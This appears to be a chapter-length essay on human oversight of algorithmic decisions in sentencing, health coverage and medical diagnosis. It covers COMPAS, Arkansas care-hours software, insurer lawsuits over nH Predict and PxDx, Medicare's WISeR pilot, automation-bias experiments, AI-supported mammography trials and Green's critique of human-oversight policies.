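In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court had to decide how far a judge may rely on a risk score in sentencing. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, mentioning that COMPAS rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that using the score was unfair because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and the tool took his sex into account.

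The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS when deciding, for example, whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison or what conditions to set for supervision. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live in the community. A judge who uses a score has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently.

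The court also required a written warning to the judge in any report that includes a COMPAS score. The warning must state that the method is secret, that the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders and not individuals, that some studies suggest the tool may rate minority offenders too high, and that nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.

These limits are hard to enforce. A score can change a sentence even when the judge lists the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record as independent reasons. Albright's results suggest that recommendations do have such effects, and neither the judge nor an appeal court could detect them in a single case. The same difficulty arises in the SCHUFA case, where the EU Court of Justice asked whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. The warning may make judges more careful, but it does not specify how much less weight to give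 the score.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court held that the prison service had broken its legal duty to keep accurate information, because it used risk tools on Indigenous prisoners without checking that the tools worked for that group. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the mother of a man killed in New Jersey sued the PSA's funders. A court had released the alleged killer after a PSA. A US federal appeals court held that the PSA was not a "product" under the state's product liability law, so she could not get compensation under that law. In November 2020, California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments.

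Courts have also begun to make rules about language models. In 2023, a Colombian judge ruled that an insurer had to waive fees for an autistic child's treatment, and quoted answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court let the ruling stand in 2024 because the judge had reached the decision before consulting the program. The court said that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning about facts, evidence and law, and ordered the judiciary to write guidelines. The EU AI Act similarly says that the final decision must remain human.

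California adopted a rule in 2025 that requires any court allowing generative AI to have a written policy on confidentiality, bias and checking for errors. The rule covers court staff, and judges when they do administrative work. Only a separate, non-binding standard covers judges deciding cases, and it advises them to take similar precautions.

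## Algorithms, clinicians and insurers in health care

Doctors and insurers both use software that assesses patients, but doctors are better able to check its results. If a program tells a hospital doctor that an X-ray looks like pneumonia, the doctor can study the X-ray, listen to the patient's chest and disagree. If a program suggests that an insurer stop paying for someone's rehabilitation, the employee who signs the refusal usually sees only a file. That employee is in much the same position as the officer in Ana Novak's agency.

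### Weekly care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for aides who help people with disabilities to wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to set the number of hours. According to Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials then approved a new version of the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. The state chose a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which worked in three steps:

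1. A nurse visited and filled in a long standard questionnaire.
2. Software used about 60 of the answers, on matters such as fever, weight loss and use of a ventilator, to put the person in one of 23 groups.
3. Each group had a fixed number of hours.

The nurse still met the person but no longer decided how much care they got. What the nurse noticed could affect the decision only through the answers to the questionnaire, and small differences in those answers could greatly reduce someone's care. Suppose the questionnaire rates how much help someone needs with four daily tasks, for a total score between 4 and 18, and people who score 11 or more get 37 hours of care a week while those who score lower get 25 (the hours are invented). If the nurse rates one task one point lower, someone who would have scored 11 loses 12 hours a week, almost a third of their care.

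*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), by Colin Lecher for The Verge, describes the results. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Another person's assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The answer was true in a sense, but the software treated a missing foot like a healthy one. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, found that the same people got very different results when nurses assessed them again, which suggests that the questionnaire would have failed a simple reliability test.

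The software also contained mistakes, which emerged during the litigation. The state's supplier had installed a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes, and had miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. None of them could have found it by reading the letter that announced the cut.

Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people who had lost hours of care, reports that about 100 of them came to the organisation within a year. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours a week and had lost 20% to 60% of those hours. These figures do not represent everyone in the programme, because people who look for a lawyer are likely to have lost more than average, and some participants gained hours. The state had published nothing showing who had gained or lost hours. The head of the responsible division and senior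 staff testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm.

The courts ruled against the state without deciding whether the groups measured need properly. In 2016 a federal judge found that the letters to several recipients did not explain the cuts well enough. In a separate state case, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, and in May 2018 a Little Rock judge struck down the RUGs rule because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it.

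The old system was also flawed, because two nurses could give different hours to people with the same needs. A fixed method removes that inconsistency, but the state could have kept the groups as a starting point and let nurses depart from them for a stated reason, which in the amputee's case would have taken about one sentence to write.

### nH Predict and UnitedHealth

In Arkansas, the software itself set the number of hours of care people received. The American insurer UnitedHealth says its software does not make such decisions, and a court in Minnesota may have to rule on whether that is true.

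UnitedHealth uses software called nH Predict in its Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within Medicare. The software belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient leaving hospital with earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care, for example in a nursing home. Two families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One was the family of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days, and his family then paid for about a year until he died.

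The plaintiffs allege that the company used the estimate to override patients' doctors. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found internal documents that reportedly gave staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If that report is right, staff had almost no room to adjust a stay to the patient's needs. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* includes a company spokesperson's response that the tool only helps inform families and caregivers about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

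No court has decided which account is correct. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The contract claim relies on plan documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting all or part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

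The case is not yet a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the judge to make it one. The court expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In August, UnitedHealth was seeking to add a new defence about how insurance premiums are set, which the plaintiffs opposed as too late (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

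### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The dispute over Cigna, another large insurer, concerns refusals that doctors did sign. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a Cigna program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether Cigna pays for the billed test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If the procedure and diagnosis codes do not match, the claim goes to a company doctor, who according to ProPublica could reject a whole batch of claims without opening any patient's file.

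NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) repeats the central figures. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Novak's officer spent 18 seconds on each file, fifteen times as long. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that one doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same pace.

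Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in a court filing quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. It has also said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI. Although patients may still be billed, Cigna has said that nobody goes without care because of PxDx, since it runs after they have been treated.

The short review time does not prove that the refusals were wrong. If a plan never pays for a certain test with a certain diagnosis, a doctor who read the whole file might usually reach the same answer. But 1.2 seconds is not enough to find the cases where the file would change the answer, such as when the treating doctor's office forgot to put a second diagnosis on the bill. If Cigna owed its members a doctor's judgement on medical need, by promise or by law, it is hard to see how such a brief review could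 have provided it.

On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the class claims to proceed. Courthouse News notes that the ruling did not address whether the claims were true, and that the judge dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not handled their bills. Another plaintiff has since left the case. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that both sides filed on August 12 lists two remaining named plaintiffs and a class that the court has not yet certified. Later that month, the parties asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

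### What successful appeals prove

Both lawsuits rely on how often insurers reverse denials on appeal. Axios reports a rate of around 80% for Cigna, and the complaint against UnitedHealth uses a reversal rate of over 90% to claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Official and independent figures are also high, though they cover years and services that only partly overlap.

| Requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
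|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 | – | 11.5% | 80.7%, wholly or partly |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | – | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | 14% | – | 47% |
| Marketplace plans for individuals, largest insurers, 2025 | 18% | – | 43% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility, 19 Medicare Advantage organisations, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
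| The same, where naviHealth handled the request | 14% | – | 97% |

The first row comes from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The next three come from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), also by KFF, which covers non-urgent requests. The nursing figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). They cover admissions, while the lawsuit is mostly about ending stays that have already begun. The inspector general's summary does not mention nH Predict.

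The 95% success rate on appeal covers only the refusals that people appealed. Of every 100 people refused a nursing place, 18 appealed and about 17 won. Nobody examined the other 82 refusals, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 17%, if none of those was wrong, to 99%, if all of them were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the overall rate below 95%, unless the decision to appeal depends more on money and nerve than on the strength of the case, as Huq suspects.

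A reversal also does not necessarily mean that the first reviewer misread the file. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. The reversal of Novak's refusal after her doctor's letter arrived would be an example. The distinction makes little difference to the patient, since a phone call might have produced the document the first time.

Reversal rates also depend on the insurer's procedures. Centene reversed more than 90% of its appealed Medicare Advantage refusals in 2025, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the inspector general has suggested that this leads plans to review the first appeal more carefully. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no automatic outside review, and their reversal rates are lower. A low rate may therefore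 reflect either sound initial decisions or poor review of appeals.

### Who must decide a refusal

American rules on software used in health coverage decisions mostly don't restrict approvals but require a person to be involved in refusals. They differ on who that person must be and what they must review.

| Rule | Who must decide or review a refusal | What that person has to consider |
|---|---|---|
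| Medicare Advantage, since January 2024 | A physician or other health professional with expertise in the relevant field | The patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes |
| California's SB 1120, since January 2025 | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical question | The treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances |
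| WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare, since January 2026 | A licensed clinician working for the contractor | Whether the request meets Medicare's existing coverage criteria |
| Arizona's HB 2175, since July 2026 | The insurer's medical director, reviewing each refusal individually | The case itself, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on someone else's recommendation |

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that its rule for private plans lets an insurer use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but not end care based on that prediction alone. The insurer must establish that the patient's current condition no longer requires that level of care. If UnitedHealth's staff had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length after January 2024, they would have had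 trouble complying, because recovery is rarely that predictable. Most of the conduct alleged in the Minnesota lawsuit predates the rule.

SB 1120 applies the same idea to health plans that California regulates. The software may not base its result solely on data about a group of patients, and it may not itself "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical need. It can still approve requests, sort them or draft a summary. Federal law keeps states from regulating plans in which an employer pays the medical bills itself, so SB 1120 does not cover them. Most Americans with insurance through work have such a plan.

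Other states have followed with different wording. Solum's *AI Prior Authorization in 2026*, a software company's guide for doctors, groups Texas, Arizona and Maryland as states that forbid AI as the sole basis for a refusal. That description fits Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, better than Texas's, which since September 2025 has barred automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly". Maryland's, in force since October 2025, bars software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care. If a law forbids AI only as the sole basis for a refusal, an insurer could comply by adding a doctor who agrees with the software. Under Texas's wording, a refusal that started as a software recommendation is open to challenge even if a doctor signed it, although a court would have to find out what the doctor did.

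None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. California's comes closest to ruling out a 1.2-second review, since nobody can review and consider a patient's history in that time, but the regulator would need the insurer's logs to find out how long a review took.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR, the Medicare pilot in six states, will test how well requiring a human reviewer works when a company has a financial reason to refuse approval. Until this year, doctors seldom had to ask for approval before treating patients in traditional Medicare. In the pilot states, they now need it for 13 kinds of service that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. One reason for suspicion is Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds. It rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push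 Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

A doctor who wants to give such an injection uploads the patient's medical records. Software compares them with Medicare's criteria and can approve the request at once. If the software does not approve it, a clinician has to review the request before the company can refuse it. The doctor can resubmit as often as necessary and ask to speak to a clinician. A doctor who skips the request can still treat the patient, but a clinician then reviews the bill before Medicare pays.

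CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how the companies earn money. For each valid refusal, CMS takes the average price of the service in the region, applies a discount, and pays the company a share of the rest, adjusted for quality. With an invented price of $500, a 10% discount and a share of 20%, a refusal would earn

500 × 0.9 × 0.2 = $90

and an approval would earn nothing. CMS withholds or takes back the money if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. Appeals alone would be a weak check, since people appealed only 6.4% of refused requests in traditional Medicare in 2022, according to KFF. Resubmission is easier and probably matters more. The quality adjustment seems too small to make much difference. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, which in the example would leave at least $81.

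The same records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington State, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate alone is not proof of a problem, because the pilot could be stopping a lot of waste. More worryingly, CMS itself wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions", as Hanson reports. CMS also found 459 cases in New Jersey waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, had told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

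In Texas, the companies approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites from EFF's lawsuit. If those figures describe the same requests, human reviewers approved 22 of every 38 that had not been approved at first. In that case, the reviewers were evidently not just confirming the first decisions, and most of the requests held up at the first stage should have passed.

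Other refusals suggest that a reviewer did not read the file closely. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had written four times in one patient's record that the patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness as the reason. Some doctors suspect that AI made the symptom up. The head of Humata, Oklahoma's contractor, has not heard of any such case, and a tired person could have made the same mistake. Either way, a clinician was supposed to have confirmed the refusal. Humata also says that its software gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases where the medical data support approval. The other 12% of patients who qualify have to wait for a person to decide, and the figure does not cover how many of them that person refuses.

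The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared patient records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country, before and after the pilot began. Steroid injections fell 15% below the expected level, and the other targeted services fell nearly 20% below it (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026), so a general fall in treatment is an unlikely explanation.

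Levin-Scherz also notes that the records include patients who are not in Medicare. If only half the patients who get these injections were subject to the pilot and the rest carried on as before, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among those subject to it.

Neprash says the study cannot show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Some patients will have avoided a pointless injection, but others, like an Oklahoma cattle farmer interviewed by KFF Health News, may have been put off by another long drive to fill in a form. When patients are put off in this way, the saving involves neither a refusal nor a clinician's judgement. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks. Sen. Cantwell's office published the survey in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior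 Authorization Requirement*. Cantwell opposes the pilot, but the government's own letters about backlogs make the survey believable.

In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee had voted in June to ban funding for the pilot, but that bill stalled. The current funding law, which keeps the pilot going, expires on December 11, 2026.

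### Doctors with wrong advice

A doctor with the patient in the room should be harder to mislead than a reviewer who has only a file. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate a language model's output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got correct advice throughout. For the others, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% in the first group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21).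 If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on each of them.

In an earlier trial by the same group, with 58 doctors, access to unaltered advice from the same kind of model raised scores by about 27 points compared with ordinary resources such as internet searches. The model alone scored higher still on average, but the doctors did better in roughly three in ten cases, typically where the patient's circumstances or a warning sign changed how the case should be judged. The doctors' scores therefore rose or fell considerably with the quality of the advice, and a short course had not taught them to tell good advice from bad reliably.

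One reply is that the software should give reasons for its output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American clinicians, who looked at the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. Without the software's help, their diagnoses were correct 73.0% of the time.

| Type of AI advice | Change in accuracy | Change when the AI also gave an explanation |
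|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One of the biased models, for instance, diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, and with a biased model the highlighted parts often had nothing to do with the disease. Clinicians could have noticed this from the X-ray, but the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. Taken at face value, the figures for diagnoses made without explanations imply that a hospital would lose more than it gained if its tool behaved like the biased model in more than about a fifth of cases (2.9 ÷ 14.2).

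Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, very experienced radiologists got 46% right and inexperienced ones 20%.

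All of these doctors worked on written cases or old images and knew that no patient would suffer. They also saw wrong answers far more often than they would with a good commercial product. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how often software misleads doctors in practice, but they show that a qualified person looking at the original evidence will often accept the software's answer when it is wrong.

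Evidence from ordinary clinics is more encouraging. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a program that checks the clinician's notes during a visit and alerts the clinician only if it detects a likely mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who rated a sample of these visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The clinicians had formed a view before any alert appeared, and they could still ask the patient another question.

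### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for combining doctors and software comes from reading mammograms, the task on which Dratsch's radiologists did badly. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their screening mammograms read in one of two ways. For one group, two radiologists read every image, as usual. For the other, software first gave each image a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. One radiologist then read the images with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. A radiologist still decided whether to call each woman back.

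Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of readings and of cancers found at screening come from Hernström and colleagues' earlier report on the trial (2025).

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
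| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no more false alarms. The 80.5% is simply 338 ÷ (338 + 82).

This percentage can rise without helping anybody, because some of the cancers found grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. With AI support the radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, a 12% drop in the rate, which could be due to chance. Of the 76, 23 were non-invasive, the kind most likely to be harmless. Leaving those 23 out lowers the percentage from 80.5% to 79.3%, so they account for little of the gain. The trial has not shown whether fewer women will die, and it would need many more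 years to do so.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study of 463,094 women by Eisemann and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Radiologists who used the AI software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and those who did not found 5.7. The women were not assigned at random, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. When a radiologist called an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent some images that the software had labelled normal for further discussion, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer.

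### Why screening works better than coverage review

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw the original image, just as the Swedish ones did, so access to the evidence cannot be the whole explanation. Dratsch had arranged for the suggestions to be wrong in 12 of the 40 images in the main part of the experiment. Screening software that erred that often would never have reached a trial with 106,000 women. The Swedish trial also measured the results of the whole arrangement, including a second radiologist for the images most likely to show cancer, rather than whether a radiologist catches the software's mistakes. An individual radiologist there may have been just as easy to mislead, but misled less often because the software made fewer mistakes.

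Screening software can reach that standard because its developers can find out when it is wrong. A woman called back has further tests, often within weeks, and a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in a year or two. Hardly anybody collects the same kind of information about coverage decisions. If an insurer refuses to cover a nursing home stay and the patient goes home and falls, the hospital records the fall, but the insurer does not record an error. An insurer that learns only from its own past decisions has the same problem as Novak's agency with its list of refusals.

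How well software can decide also depends on the question. Whether an image contains a suspicious area is a narrow question that a biopsy can answer. Whether care is "medically necessary" depends on the patient's prospects, the alternatives, whether there are stairs at home and the terms of the insurance policy. Software can handle some parts of that well, such as checking whether an X-ray report is in the file, and much of WISeR's approval work seems to consist of checks of this kind. Problems arise when a mismatch on such a point leads to a refusal, and the clinician who has to confirm it has the same records as the software and cannot examine the patient.

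Insurers could narrow the gap without examining every patient. A reviewer who doubts that someone still needs rehabilitation can telephone the physiotherapist who saw them that morning. Medicare could also draw a random sample of refusals under WISeR, pay for an independent doctor to examine those patients, and count how many needed the treatment. CMS already audits whether decisions follow its coverage criteria, but an audit of the file would not have found that the person recorded as having no foot problems was missing a foot.

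## When human review corrects errors and when it does not

Suppose Ana Novak's agency hires a reviewer to recheck every claim its software refuses. The reviewer will grant some sound claims, which corrects errors, and some unsound ones, which creates new errors. The agency will make fewer mistakes overall only if the corrected errors outnumber the new ones.

### A careful reviewer and a hasty one

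In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with identical records, 300 are sound and 700 are not. The software refuses them all and makes 300 errors, the fewest possible for any rule that uses only the record. A careful reviewer phones the claimants, grants 80% of the sound claims and wrongly grants 10% of the unsound ones. A hasty reviewer relies on general impressions and grants 50% of the sound claims and 40% of the unsound ones.

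| | Sound claims refused | Unsound claims paid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Careful reviewer | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Hasty reviewer | 150 | 280 | 430 |

The hasty reviewer corrects wrong decisions for 150 people, and an agency could publicize those cases, but it would make 130 more mistakes overall than before.

Let *s* be the share of sound claims that a reviewer grants and *w* the share of unsound claims. The reviewer removes 300*s* errors and adds 700*w*, so review helps only if

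300*s* > 700*w*, which means *s* > (7/3)*w*

For the careful reviewer, *s* is eight times *w*. For the hasty reviewer it is only 1.25 times *w*, well short of 7/3.

The 7/3 is the ratio of unsound to sound claims among those refused, so it changes when the software does. If only 50 of the 1,000 refused claims were sound, *s* would have to be more than 19 times *w*. Even the careful reviewer would then correct 40 errors and add 95. An agency that improves its software may therefore need better reviewers than before, or fewer of them.

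The condition also gives both kinds of error equal weight. If refusing a sound claim does twice as much harm as paying an unsound one, the 7/3 falls to 7/6, and the hasty reviewer does slightly more good than harm.

### Green's critique

Laws that require human oversight generally assume that the reviewer will be careful. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings, and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption.

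Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. These rules do not cover the many public systems in which a person already makes the final decision, and an agency can avoid them by adding a token signature. Another 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, which Green thinks does little good because people tend to override systems at the wrong times. The remaining seven require "meaningful" involvement without defining it. They usually imply that the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands it and weighs all the relevant information. Most officials in high-stakes settings can already disagree, and Green finds little evidence that people do the other two.

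Much of the critique rests on automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an official might pay a fraudulent claim unchecked because the software had not flagged it. In a commission error, a person follows the system against the evidence, for example by refusing Novak because of her four points although the doctor's letter is in the file. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

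People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, often after seeing the system err once. So the problem is more that people cannot tell when to trust software than that they trust it too much. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 studies that compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of them.

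Green also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot the machine's mistakes, which is harder than the original task.

Green also objects that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable and shifts the blame for them. Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the system.

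### Experts who did not follow the score

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested admissions officers at a highly selective US university in their ordinary work. The officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on whom the university had admitted in the past. The researchers built two models of about equal accuracy, one trained on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, usually by one or two points. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see.

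If officers had simply followed the score, an applicant's chances would have depended on that random choice. Where the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Even a one-point effect would be substantial, since it is a quarter of the 4% admission rate. The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have taken it seriously but ignored small differences. Neither explanation would show that they corrected the models' mistakes, because nobody could say which score was right.

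The university made it easy for officers to go against the score. It presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, set no cut-off, and gave officers essays and recommendation letters that the score did not fully reflect.

Lee and colleagues also summarise research on child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about suspected neglect see a risk score. One study found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In another, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between how often the county followed up reports about Black and white children, and staff reduced that gap to 9%. A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate, but these results are evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. However,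 in a separate experiment they cite, people who monitored recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were at their worst.

### Approval before use

Green proposes making agencies justify a system in two stages before they use it, rather than removing people and letting the software run alone.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the software is suitable for the decision. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the software is, and Green includes police facial recognition among these. For other uses, suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well tests support the software.

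| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable software | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| Reliable software | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people |

Where the table lists "mainly or only people", the agency may add software if research shows that the software improves people's decisions. If the plan relies on people to oversee the software, the agency must show by experiment that they can, ideally first with volunteers and then with its own staff. It must also keep checking this after the launch.

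In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the system. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model. City departments there have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests extending the procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft and answers comments. A court struck down Arkansas's care-hours system partly because the state had not given proper notice of this kind.

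One objection to the proposal is that people can write dishonest justifications. The Robodebt plan submitted to Cabinet falsely stated that the assessment of income would not change. Publishing the plan might have helped, because outsiders could have asked how the department planned to calculate fortnightly earnings. Another objection is that a public vote can make a poor system look legitimate, perhaps more than a clerk's signature does. People on benefits are also a small group of voters.

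Green's proposal also requires an agency that wants to add software to show that the software improves decisions, but does not require an agency that relies on people alone to show that those people decide well. Nobody would have to test the decisions of the asylum judges who disagreed so widely about similar applicants. Green points out that other rules constrain officials' discretion, but the proposal does not require anyone to check that these rules work.

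Two rounds of experiments and a public consultation also take time. Wisconsin could hardly have run them during its backlog, though it could have done so before the pandemic.

Finally, approval in advance mostly catches faults that affect many people. A council could have noticed that the form had no box for people who asked their employer for a change, but it could not have found out about Novak's father. Green would keep human review where evidence supports it, so we need to know what makes review work.

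### Whether the reviewer can learn anything new

A reviewer who sees only the data the software used cannot tell the 300 sound claims from the 700 others. Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims were even worse off, because they were given a warning without the reason for it.

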